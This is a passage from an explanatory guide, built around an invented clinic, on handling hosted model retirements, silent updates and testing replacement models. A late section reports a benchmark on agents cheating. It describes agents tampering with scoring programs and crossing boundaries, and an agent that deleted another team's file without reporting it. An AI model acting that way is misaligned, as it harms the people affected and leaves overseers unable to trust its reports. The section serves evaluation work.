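The clinic's drafting system may not count as high-risk, but a system that sorted emergency patients by urgency would. The EU has postponed the main high-risk duties, so a European deployer should check when they apply to its system. It should also check whether it is legally the provider, because it would then have to send the reports itself. Either way, the deployer would need traces from the day of the incident to meet a 15-day deadline.

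## Preparing for the model to change or be withdrawn

The invented clinic may learn from monitoring that its drafts have got worse, but it can't always return to the earlier version of the model, because the model is hosted and the clinic has no copy.

### Four kinds of change

Four events can leave a deployer without the system it tested:

| Event | Who decides | Usual warning | What the invented clinic would see |
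|---|---|---|---|
| The provider retires the model | Provider | Two weeks to a year | Every request fails, or another model answers |
| The provider points an alias to a newer version | Provider | Often none | Drafts change, and the traces may show a new model name |
| The provider changes something around a fixed model, such as a filter | Provider | Often none | Drafts change, but the traces show the same model name |
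| The clinic switches for price or quality | Clinic | As long as it needs | A planned change |

Providers often change the models behind some aliases. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that `chat-latest`, an alias for the model in ChatGPT, changed in June, August and October 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for products in regular use. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, kept the name `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in 19 months.

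An unchanged model can also behave differently because of the software around it. The provider may add its own instructions, filter the output or choose which model or server handles each request. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images. The model names stayed the same, but OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A clinic whose patients sent photographs of rashes would probably have welcomed the fix, but the error rate it had measured earlier would have been out of date.

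Routing can change the model in the middle of a conversation. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, then head of ChatGPT, as saying that OpenAI had started testing a system that could send individual messages on sensitive subjects to a different model. The statement was about ChatGPT, not the API.

Some services automatically move customers to another model when they retire one, so a retirement does not always cause an outage. According to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of some GPT-4o deployments on its Azure cloud from 9 March 2026, about three weeks before it retired them. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* lists a Google notice of 1 December 2026 about automatic routing for Gemini 2.5 models. Both sites are third-party trackers, so a deployer should confirm the details with the provider. After an automatic replacement,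 the clinic's patients could receive replies drafted by a model that nobody at the clinic had tested.

### When a cheaper model is worth the switch

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A deployer that never changes its model will miss much of this fall, because newer models can reach the same score for less, although providers sometimes cut the price of an existing model. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna 80% cheaper on 30 July 2026.

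Whether a lower price justifies a switch depends on volume. Suppose each of the clinic's 104,000 drafts a year uses 3,000 tokens of input and 600 of output, including the model's reasoning. At the prices OpenAI announced in September 2026, GPT-6 Sol would cost about $1,250 a year and GPT-6 Luna about $62. Scoring the clinic's full test takes 58 hours of staff time, so the first year's saving would cover the scoring only if staff cost less than about $20 an hour. A company with a thousand times as many drafts would save over a million dollars a year, for perhaps the same amount of testing.

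The clinic would therefore have better reason to switch if a new model made fewer serious errors on the clinic's own test.

### What providers disclose about changes

Outside researchers have studied changes in hosted models for some years. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2024), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, is an early example. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall asked instead whether an outsider could tell from public information that a change had happened.

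One study scored nine providers on 29 questions about topics such as version names, release notes, retirement policies and safety evaluations. It used public documents and ordinary API access, and checked archived copies where the current documents were insufficient. Scores averaged 16.4 out of a possible 37 and ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

| Practice | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
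| Offer identifiers that contain a version or date | 9 |
| Maintain public release notes | 8 |
| Document an identifier that customers can fix to one snapshot | 5 |
| Publish a central list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes | 2 |
| Let an outsider match the model an API serves to its published evaluation | 0 |

Anthropic came closest to letting outsiders match the evaluated model to the one served through the API, because it named the exact snapshot it had evaluated. But some of its results on dangerous capabilities came from other internal versions, and outsiders still had to trust that the API served the evaluated system. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5 gives the model family but not the dated snapshot.

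One person scored all the providers, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the providers independently. The study measured what providers disclosed, not how often their models changed, so a provider could score poorly without having changed a model. A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of a practice.

The results still matter to a deployer, because the model name in a trace is only what the provider says it served. The clinic can get better evidence by rerunning its own dangerous cases, and it should be cautious about applying a provider's published model card to the model it is using today.

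### How much notice providers give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, after which requests fail. Both companies email customers who are using an affected model.

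Google has published the earliest possible shutdown dates for stable models. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed the shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash as "Earliest February 2026". Google later set a firm date of 31 March, then postponed the shutdown to 1 June.

Customers do not always get the minimum notice that a provider has stated. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on 14 January 2027, three months later. OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice on its policy page. A user complained in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

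The same model can also have different retirement dates on different services. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. Anthropic tells customers of cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them instead of relying on an email. A deployer may depend on a model it never chose. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of Make, a tool for automating office tasks, that automations using either of two retiring Claude models would fail.

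OpenAI's largest retirement so far took effect on 23 October 2026, removing versions of several older models, including GPT-4 and o1, along with versions that customers had fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples). Developers in *Deprecation notice*, a forum thread about the announcement, struggled to work out which models it covered. The list named `gpt-4-turbo`, an alias, but not the snapshot it pointed to, and a speech model disappeared from the official page and then returned.

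Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that the shutdown went ahead on schedule. Nobody appears to have published a count of the applications that broke, so the best evidence comes from earlier retirements.

### What happened when models retired

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, a website where developers store code, for commits (saved changes) that moved software away from models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kim found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects. Of these, 5,139 matched an official retirement, and 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down.

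Two people then checked 300 of the matched commits and found that only 62% were migrations. The others included updates to lists of models and changes that mentioned the retired name. False matches were more common before shutdown than after, so Kim's adjustment for them raised the estimated share of migrations made after shutdown from 72% to 82%, with a 95% interval from 79% to 84%. The median migration came 39 days after shutdown.

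The two checkers classed only 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a working product, although the abstract describes late changes as following a breakdown. Another 45% looked like planned changes, with no fault mentioned, and 14% were tidying up. Some of these projects may have been idle or stopped using the model before anyone edited the code.

Longer notice went with fewer late migrations. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% of migrations were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, an interface for building chatbots, and only 13% of those migrations were late. Kim's statistical model describes the relationship as

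ln(odds of a late migration) = constant − 1.36 × ln(days of notice)

where the odds are the number of late migrations for each one made on time. Tripling the notice multiplies the odds by 3^(−1.36), or about 0.22. If 89% of migrations were late with 60 days' notice, the model would predict about 64% with 180 days.

Longer notice may not have caused the difference. The Assistants API required developers to rewrite code instead of changing a name, which may have made them plan earlier. OpenAI gave 183 days' notice for a vision model, yet 97% of the matched commits for it came after shutdown. With only 13 retirements to compare, the correlation between notice and lateness was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.06).

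Some of the failures developers described were hard to notice. In 14 of 180 genuine migrations, the software had hidden the error, for example by showing an apology, returning nothing or switching to demonstration data. A program that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

Kim could see only public commits that named the retired model. Private companies may do better or worse, and abandoned projects would not appear. A project's popularity made almost no difference, and experience didn't seem to help much either. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of commits were late for the first retirement and 73% were late for later ones, although fixes for the later ones came sooner. A sample this small could hide a moderate improvement.

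### Keeping a retirement calendar

A notice helps only if it reaches someone who will act on it. Providers email the account that uses the model, and Kim notes that this fails when the account belongs to a contractor. Several developers learned from an error message that a model had been retired.

The clinic should list every model it uses, whether directly or through another company's product. Each entry should give the model's exact identifier, where the clinic uses it, its shutdown date and the person responsible for it. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model, which can reveal forgotten uses. OpenAI's API includes an optional shutdown date in its list of models, so a program can check it every day. The independent website endoflife.date publishes a machine-readable calendar for Claude models, which is useful as a second check.

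The responsible person also has to know how long a replacement takes. Suppose the clinic allows two weeks to run and score its test, two weeks for a silent trial, and four weeks each at 5% and 25% of patients before moving everyone. The whole process takes 12 weeks, or 84 days:

| Notice | Days | Days to spare in the invented plan |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's minimum | 60 | −24 |
| OpenAI's notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 92 | 8 |
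| OpenAI's minimum for generally available models | About 183 | About 99 |

With 60 days' notice, the clinic could not repeat its original launch schedule. It would have to shorten a stage, write replies by hand for more than three weeks, or start work on the replacement before the provider announced a shutdown date. The last option is the safest, so the calendar should include a review date for each model, long before any notice arrives. No study has tested whether a calendar that someone is responsible for prevents late migrations, but Kim suggests an automatic check that blocks software updates as the shutdown date approaches.

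### Making the software easy to change

In 94% of the migrations Kim studied, developers had to edit source code, not just a configuration file or documentation, and in 26% they had to change the model's name in at least three files. The clinic should store the name once, in its configuration, together with the model's settings.

Changing the model name in the software may not be enough. For example, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature, and its tools work only through one of OpenAI's two main interfaces. Software that still sent the old settings could fail. Systems that retrieve documents, like the clinic's, needed a median of 155 added lines of code, compared with 6 for systems that only sent a prompt.

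Many teams also use an abstraction layer, software that lets an application call several providers in the same way. Only 3% of the migrations took place in code that already had one, and 70% of these came after shutdown, compared with 72% of those without a layer. Kim concludes that a layer makes the fix smaller, but the median number of lines added was 20 in projects with a layer and 8 in those without one, perhaps because projects with layers were more complicated. A layer can make switching easier, but someone still has to decide to switch and check the result.

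### Making failures visible

When a model has been withdrawn, the provider returns an error. OpenAI's error, which a developer quotes in *The model gpt-4o-audio does not exist*, has the code 404 and the label `model_not_found`. Customers who have lost access to a model that still exists get the same error. Temporary overload produces a 503 error instead, and sending requests too quickly can produce a 429.

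The clinic's software can wait and retry after a 503 or 429, but after a 404 it should immediately alert the person responsible and tell staff to write replies themselves. It should never turn an error into text that looks like a draft. If it wrote "Sorry, we are unable to answer your question" into the staff inbox, a hurried reviewer might send that to a patient with chest pain.

The clinic can test the alarm by putting a made-up model name into a copy of the system that handles no real messages. If nobody receives an alert within a few minutes, the alarm would probably also fail when a real model is retired. The evidence for this practice comes from individual failures in Kim's study, not from a comparison of systems with and without alarms.

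### Storing prompts and tests independently

*AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes prompts as specifications of behaviour, which a new model may interpret differently. It recommends keeping every version and changing either the model or the prompt, but not both at once. This advice is based on reasoning and practical experience, not an experiment.

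The clinic should keep its prompts and test cases where it can use them with any provider. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that on 30 November it would close its evaluation tools and its service for storing reusable prompts. A customer that stored its only test there could have lost that test just when it needed to compare models.

The test should also include saved outputs from the current model. Once a provider shuts a model down, the clinic can no longer try new cases on it. In October 2026 someone on OpenAI's forum was looking for archived outputs from a GPT-3.5 snapshot that had left general service two years earlier. The clinic should rerun its full test soon after it receives a retirement notice, while the old model still works.

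Few developers seem to measure the effect of switching models. In Kim's sample, 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression tests. Some teams may have tested without saying so, but only 11% of the code changes contained a line that looked like a check.

### Approving a second model

A second model from another provider could keep drafts available during an outage or if the first model is withdrawn at unexpectedly short notice. It also protects against losing access for other reasons. Abraham and Bucknall recount that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a clause about competing products.

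The second model has to meet the same release limits as the main one. Switching automatically to an untested model whenever the main one failed would create the problem the clinic was trying to avoid. The clinic also needs a privacy agreement with the second provider before sending it any patient's message.

Keeping a second model tested as a fallback takes staff time even if the clinic never uses it. Running the full test on it twice a year would require 116 hours of scoring, and its provider could withdraw it too. A small clinic might reasonably decide to have staff write replies instead, provided they can handle 2,000 messages a week until a replacement is ready. A service that could not manage that would have a stronger case for a second model.

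There is no good evidence yet that having a second provider prevents disruption. Of the migrations that named a new model, 16% added another provider alongside the old one and 8% switched providers. Kim did not measure how well using two providers worked afterwards.

### Putting notice into the contract

A policy on a website gives the clinic less protection than a contract, because the provider can revise it. A deployer with enough bargaining power could ask for:

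- a minimum notice period, with any exceptions spelled out
- notice to a named role at the clinic as well as to the account holder
- notice of changes to filters, routing and added instructions, even if the model name stays the same
- permission to test the service and share the results with auditors
- continued access for a fixed time if the replacement fails the clinic's test

It would be better for a clinic to have written permission to test the model, even though checking its own drafts is not building a rival one. Six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's study had terms that either banned benchmarking or might discourage it by broadly restricting competing uses.

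OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. A small clinic probably can't negotiate such terms itself and may have to get them through a software supplier. It should then ask how much notice the supplier will give, because a supplier that takes 30 days to forward a 60-day notice leaves the clinic only 30 days to prepare.

### Choosing between a snapshot and an alias

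A snapshot is usually the better choice for the clinic. It keeps the model fixed, so the clinic can test a replacement before patients are affected. Its main drawback is that it stops working suddenly when the provider withdraws it, but this risk is manageable if someone keeps track of the withdrawal date. In Kim's study, the checkers agreed that a fixed snapshot had contributed to the problem in only 6 of 118 genuine migrations.

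An alias may keep working when a snapshot is retired, but the clinic should not rely on this. OpenAI's shutdown list for 11 December 2026 includes both the alias `gpt-5` and its dated snapshot. An alias can therefore expose the clinic to untested changes for months and still stop working.

An identifier alone does not always show whether it refers to a fixed model. Anthropic's newer identifiers, for example, refer to fixed models even though they contain no date. The clinic should look for a written statement that the model behind a name will not change, and compare the requested and returned names in its traces.

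An alias can be reasonable for low-stakes work. A team that summarises its own meetings may prefer to get improvements automatically rather than maintain a test. The clinic could also run the 70 dangerous cases each month on an alias outside its live service, for early signs of how newer models behave.

### Running a model from downloadable weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A deployer that downloads them can run the model for as long as its licence and hardware allow, and no provider can change or retire that copy. This is especially useful for a deployer that fine-tunes its model. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model along with its base model. Migrations of fine-tuned applications in Kim's study required a median of 693 added lines of code, although that group had only 62 commits.

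The deployer then has to supply the computers, keep them secure, handle busy periods and repair faults at night, all of which a provider would otherwise do. For a clinic with about 300 drafts a day, hiring people to do this could cost far more than using a hosted model.

If the clinic rents a host for a downloadable model, the host may still withdraw it, as DigitalOcean does with models on its platform, but the clinic can take the same weights elsewhere. It should test the new host as well, since hosts can store a model's numbers at different precision to save memory, and this can change the output. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision for each model. Replicate gave each deployment an identifier calculated from its contents, which would let a customer confirm later that the version had not changed.

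Keeping the same weights indefinitely would also preserve the model's faults, and the model would lack information about medicines introduced after its training unless the clinic supplied it. A hosted snapshot with a tested way to replace it is probably more practical for the invented clinic. A hospital that must revalidate its system for many months after each change might have good reason to run its own copy.

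## Testing and switching to a replacement model

When the hypothetical clinic changes its model, it has to repeat most of the work it did before its first launch. This time it can use the old model's results as a benchmark, because staff and patients already accept that level of quality.

A full migration could run in this order:

1. Draw up a shortlist of models that meet the clinic's needs on privacy, price and availability.
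2. Check that each one writes its output in the format the software expects.
3. Run the domain evaluation with the existing prompt.
4. Compare the old and new models case by case.
5. Adapt the prompt where cases fail, and test again.
6. Run both models on live messages, showing staff only the old model's drafts.
7. Move patients to the new model in stages.
8. Keep the old version ready as a fallback for as long as its provider serves it.
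9. Reset the review levels and obtain a new approval.

Two software companies, Verint and Tursio, have published accounts of testing a replacement model. They reached different conclusions about how much a prompt has to change.

### How Verint narrowed the field

In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, Verint, chose a replacement for Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system. The system handles an average of 5.3 million chats a month in six regions, mainly for staff in customer-service centres. It receives a question and a set of source documents, and returns either an answer with citations or a flag meaning "I don't know". Verint prefers the flag to a confident wrong answer, but the system would be little help if it used the flag too often.

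Verint's procedure has six steps, starting with the checks that need the fewest resources. Staff start with models that have passed internal vetting for bias, privacy, licensing and cost. They drop any that can't keep to the required output format. They then count each model's "I don't know" replies and compare its correct answers with the old model's. In the fourth step, they drop models that are slower, refuse more often or are measurably less correct. In the fifth, they check style, such as whether answers contain stock phrases like "according to". Finally, they choose the model or models that cover every region and type of input at the best price and quality.

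Eleven models passed the vetting. The format check removed two, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, because they did not consistently produce the structured text that Verint's software reads. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, but adding examples of correct output to its prompt solved it.

The hypothetical clinic can run a format check on hundreds of drafts in minutes because a program can do all the scoring. It should also test the settings. In Kim's study of retired models, 7.5% of the matched commits mentioned changing parameters, sometimes because the replacement rejected a setting the old model had accepted.

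### Allowing for a grader that makes mistakes

Verint planned to test correctness on 200 questions from each of two public benchmarks, HotpotQA and SQuAD, and on a small internal set of customer-service questions. Casey and colleagues give the size of the internal set as 51, although their percentages fit 94 questions. A language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, graded the answers. Before Verint relied on the model's grades, three people graded a sample of answers together without seeing those grades.

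On the internal set, the best version of the grader passed 37 of the 40 answers that the assessors judged correct, but also 5 of the 14 they judged incorrect. It did better on HotpotQA, where it passed 52 of 58 correct answers and none of the 8 incorrect ones. The SQuAD sample contained too few incorrect answers to measure how often the grader passed them, so the researchers dropped that benchmark.

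The human grading was also imperfect. On a question about whether a benefits cap affected a pensioner's wife, one of the three assessors misread the source and marked a wrong answer as correct.

To compare two models, the researchers used a Bayesian method, which expresses uncertainty about an unknown quantity as a range of values with probabilities attached. Let *t* be the share of right answers that the grader passes and *u* the share of wrong answers it passes. The calculation goes as follows:

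1. Draw plausible values of *t* and *u* from the distributions that the human grading supports. For the internal set these are Beta(38, 4) and Beta(6, 10), where each number is a count from the sample plus one.
2. Give each answer a probability of being right. This is *t*/(*t* + *u*) if the grader passed it and (1 − *t*)/(2 − *t* − *u*) if the grader failed it.
3. Average the difference between the two models over all the questions, and add random variation to allow for the limited number of questions.
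4. Repeat many times and report the range that contains the middle 90% of the results.

With the average values for the internal set, *t* = 0.905 and *u* = 0.375, an answer the grader passed has about a 71% chance of being right, and one it failed has about a 13% chance. If a new model's pass rate were 10 percentage points higher than the old one's, the estimated improvement would be only 5.8 points.

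The formulas in step 2 assume that each answer starts with a 50% chance of being right, although the assessors found 40 of the 54 internal answers right. This assumption pulls every estimate towards 50% and shrinks the differences between models. The correction for the clinic's grader doesn't make this assumption, and it would turn the same 10 points into about 19. The direction of Verint's differences is therefore more reliable than their size.

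The method also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate for every model. The researchers think this is reasonable because their grader could see the source documents and a reference answer. But in Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen, using one shared calibration badly distorted the gap between them, which is a reason to check the assumption by grading some answers from each finalist by hand.

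### What removed each candidate

The table gives the estimated change in correct answers compared with Claude 3 Haiku, in percentage points, for the models that passed the format check:

| Model | Internal set | HotpotQA | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | −9.3 | −1.3 | Removed, less correct |
| Nova Lite | +0.7 | +2.4 | Removed, no clear improvement |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 | +3.4 | Removed, no clear improvement |
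| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +9.9 | +7.2 | Removed, slower |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | +5.6 | +5.5 | Removed, more style faults |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +12.8 | +8.2 | Not chosen; high price, missing from three regions |
| Nova Pro | +5.6 | +6.8 | Not chosen; high price, missing from two regions |
| Qwen3-235B | +9.1 | +5.6 | Not chosen; missing from three regions |
| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 | +4.8 | Chosen for requests that include files |
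| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 | +6.4 | Chosen as the main model |

Verint chose Qwen3-32B over Claude 4.5 Haiku, the most accurate candidate. Qwen3-32B was available in all four listed regions outside the United States, while Claude 4.5 Haiku was available in only one. Qwen3-32B also cost less and answered in about 0.6 seconds, compared with more than one second for Claude 4.5 Haiku. It could not process files, so Verint added Nova 2 Lite for those requests. But Casey and colleagues list Nova 2 Lite in only one of the four regions, and they don't explain how customers in the other three would process files.

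Verint eliminated some models on weak evidence. Its written rule was to remove models with a measurable fall in correctness, but it also removed Nova Lite and Gemma because their intervals did not rule out a fall. Gemma's interval on the internal set ran from 4.8 points worse to 6.0 points better. The researchers acknowledge that some of these models might have stayed in with larger tests. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B's style faults rose from 2.1% to 7.5% of the internal answers, a difference of about five answers.

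All the test questions were in English, though the system serves customers in several languages. For the other languages, Verint relied on the range of languages in the models' training data and on published translation results. The researchers also do not report how the chosen models performed after the switch, so the account supports the selection method more than the final result.

### How much the prompt has to change

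After choosing its finalists, Verint tried to improve Nova 2 Lite's prompt, which its staff had written for Claude 3 Haiku. They rewrote it by hand in two versions, using the provider's advice. One put the key instructions in capitals, and the other also asked for supporting evidence. They also used Amazon's prompt-rewriting tool and MIPROv2, a program that generates prompts and keeps those that score best.

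None of the new prompts was clearly better on both test sets. Amazon's version gained 2.5 points on the internal set but lost 3.3 on HotpotQA. The best MIPROv2 version gained 8.0 points on the internal set and nothing on HotpotQA, and its "I don't know" rate rose from 2.1% to 7.5%. Putting the key instructions in capitals gained 2.6 points on the internal set and 1.7 on HotpotQA, but both intervals included zero. Casey and colleagues conclude that either the original prompt carried over surprisingly well or better prompts would take more work to find.

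*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tursio, which sells software for searching company databases, moved from GPT-4-32k to GPT-4.5-preview and then to GPT-4.1. The old prompts passed every regression test on the original model, but only 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1. When a user asked for something "over time", for example, GPT-4.1 often left out the instruction to sort the results by date. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks such as "could not find", which the software could not read.

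Tursio's staff then worked through five steps:

1. Run a set of 110 questions, drawn from customers' real use, on the new model.
2. Rewrite the prompts behind the failures.
3. Consult the provider's prompting guide while doing so.
4. Repeat until every question passes.
5. Run the regression tests, and if any fail, add similar questions to the set and start again.

The set included easy, moderate and hard questions, and the hard ones left part of the request implicit. The rewritten prompts, some of which grew from a few lines to a page, passed all the tests on GPT-4.1. The first migration took a couple of months, and Tripathi and colleagues report that the new procedure reduces this to a couple of weeks, though practice probably accounts for some of the saving. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because staff kept rewriting the prompts until the tests passed, and Tripathi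 and colleagues do not mention a separate set of unseen questions.

Several differences between the systems could explain the disagreement. Tursio's output has to be exact because one wrong column name can ruin a database query. Verint's answers are read by people, who can cope with different wording. Each Tursio query also triggers an average of 33 model calls. If every call had an independent 0.1% chance of failing, about 3.2% of queries would contain at least one failure (1 − 0.999³³).

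Tursio's and Verint's prompts also differed. Tursio's old prompts were short and relied on GPT-4 to fill in what was missing. OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1 warned that the newer model followed instructions more literally and was less likely to infer unstated rules. Verint's prompt already stated its rules on sources and formatting.

Verint also chose from eleven models partly by how well they worked with the existing prompt, so the ones it chose were bound to suit that prompt fairly well. Even so, it had to change the prompt for Qwen3-32B to fix the format. Its intervals usually extended several points on each side, which is too wide to reveal a 2-point drop like Tursio's.

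The clinic should therefore run the new model with the old prompt first. If some cases fail, staff can look for a shared cause, such as something the old model did without being told to, and change the prompt only to fix that. They should develop the changes on the 100 practice messages and keep the full test for the final check. Many developers skip this work; only 8% of the matched commits in Kim's sample changed a prompt.

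### Average gains that hide losses

A new model with a better average score can still do worse on particular cases. Xu and Wu (2026) measured this in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* for three upgrades within one series of OpenAI models: GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.4 directly to GPT-5.6 Sol. They used 900 public test items on graduate-level knowledge, olympiad mathematics and following instructions. Each model answered every item 50 times, giving 135,000 responses in total.

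For each item, Xu and Wu compared the two models' success counts with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. If one model got an item right 40 times out of 50 and the next got it right 25 times, the probability would be about 0.003. But testing 500 items at the usual 5% level would produce up to 25 false alarms on average, even if nothing had changed. They therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items to 5%. They also flagged an item only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points.

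Finally, they tested the whole procedure on data with no real change. They pooled the 100 results for each item, randomly relabelled half as "old" and half as "new", and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. For every upgrade and benchmark, at least 95% of these shuffles produced no "reliable" changes at all. The real data produced many:

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average score | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
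|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

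Upgrades that raised average scores by up to 7.3 points still led to reliably worse performance on up to 8.3% of items, although the two figures come from different benchmarks. The direct upgrade from GPT-5.4 to Sol also produced both gains and losses.

Almost all of the drop in instruction-following at the last upgrade came from formatting. Sol lost 3.9 points under strict scoring, but only 0.04 when the scoring program ignored small differences in layout. Deployers would notice this regression if their software reads the output, but might not if their staff read it.

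The researchers chose benchmarks on which the models still made mistakes, so these rates are probably higher than a deployer would see on easy work. They also studied only one company's models. But every comparison showed both gains and losses, so a deployer should expect both.

Few deployers can run each test item 50 times. To mimic an ordinary test, Xu and Wu also picked one response at random from each model for each item. Of the 202 reliable regressions across all the comparisons, only 87 showed up as a change from right to wrong. Another 88 items changed from right to wrong without being reliably worse. A single run therefore misses more than half of the real regressions, and about half of those it appears to find may not be real.

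### Comparing the two models case by case

Suppose the invented clinic has added cases from audits and incidents since its launch, so that its test now contains 500. The old model's drafts are acceptable in 450 cases and the new model's in 460. Because both models answered the same cases, the clinic can sort the results into four groups:

| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 430 | 20 |
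| Old model fails | 30 | 20 |

The 430 cases that both models pass and the 20 that both fail do not help to show which is better. All the evidence is in the 50 cases where the results differ, of which the new model fixed 30 and broke 20. If the models were equally good, each of these 50 would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. The exact form of McNemar's test calculates how often 50 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20:

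*p* = 2 × Σ C(50, *x*) / 2⁵⁰, summed over *x* from 0 to 20, ≈ 0.20

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 20% of the time, so the clinic can't conclude that the new model is better. For a split of 33 to 17, that probability would have been about 3%.

Nor does a *p* of 0.20 show that the models are equally good. For that, the clinic needs an interval around the difference of 2 points. With *b* cases broken, *c* fixed and *n* in total, an approximate 95% interval is

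(*c* − *b*)/*n* ± 1.96 √[ *b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)²/*n* ] / *n*

which runs from 0.8 points worse to 4.8 points better. If the clinic had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 2 points in exchange for a model that would stay available, the new one would qualify on this measure. The clinic should also make the comparison separately for each part of its test.

A clinician must still read all 20 broken cases. Suppose 17 of them give the wrong opening hours or omit a telephone number, one misstates a dose, and two omit the advice to seek emergency care. The two omissions of emergency advice alone would exceed the clinic's limit of one failure among its 70 dangerous cases, and 30 fixes to minor errors would not make up for them. The clinic would have to correct the fault and test again, or choose another model.

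Some of the 20 broken cases may have failed by chance on a single run. The clinic can check by running the changed cases several more times, but it should include the 30 fixed cases as well as the 20 broken ones, and use both models. Rerunning only the broken cases and removing those that passed the second time would bias the result towards the new model. Five more runs of 50 cases on two models would produce 500 drafts, which would take one scorer about 25 hours. If that is too much, the clinic should start with the dangerous cases, where a single failure still counts.

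### Changes in conduct

Models can also differ in how they go about a task, particularly when they work as agents, which take actions as well as write text. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs that involved cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work or crossing a boundary to reach a goal.

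*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

A replacement model from the same provider may behave differently. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1% (interval 1.2% to 7.8%). The newer model cheated less often in both cases, but a deployer who switches to a cheaper model could see more cheating.

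Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also makes them harder for outsiders to check. Faisal notes that the company pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The misbehavior rates from its tests apply to its own scenarios and can't be used to predict how often a model would misbehave at a clinic.

The hypothetical clinic's model mostly writes drafts, so it has few opportunities to cheat. If it could also change the appointment book, the clinic would need to check those changes as well as its replies when testing it. A new model might cancel one patient's appointment to give another an earlier one, and a scorer who read only its reply would pass it if the reply was good.

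Even when a model only writes text, its replacement can differ in ways that a pass rate does not measure. On Verint's internal questions, the median answer from Claude 4.5 Haiku was 160 words long, compared with 115 from the old model. On HotpotQA, Nova Pro's median answer was 18 words, compared with 109. Longer drafts would take the clinic's reviewers more time, and very short ones might leave out advice that patients need. The clinic should compare the two models' drafts on length, tone and refusal rate as well as errors.

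### Running both models and switching in stages

A candidate that passes these tests is ready for a silent parallel run. For two weeks, both models draft a reply to every message, but staff see only the old model's drafts.

Clinicians could then score 200 randomly chosen pairs of clinical drafts without knowing which model wrote which. They could use the replies that staff sent as the standard in the first silent trial, but they should not do so here. Those replies now begin as the old model's drafts, so the comparison would favour the old model.

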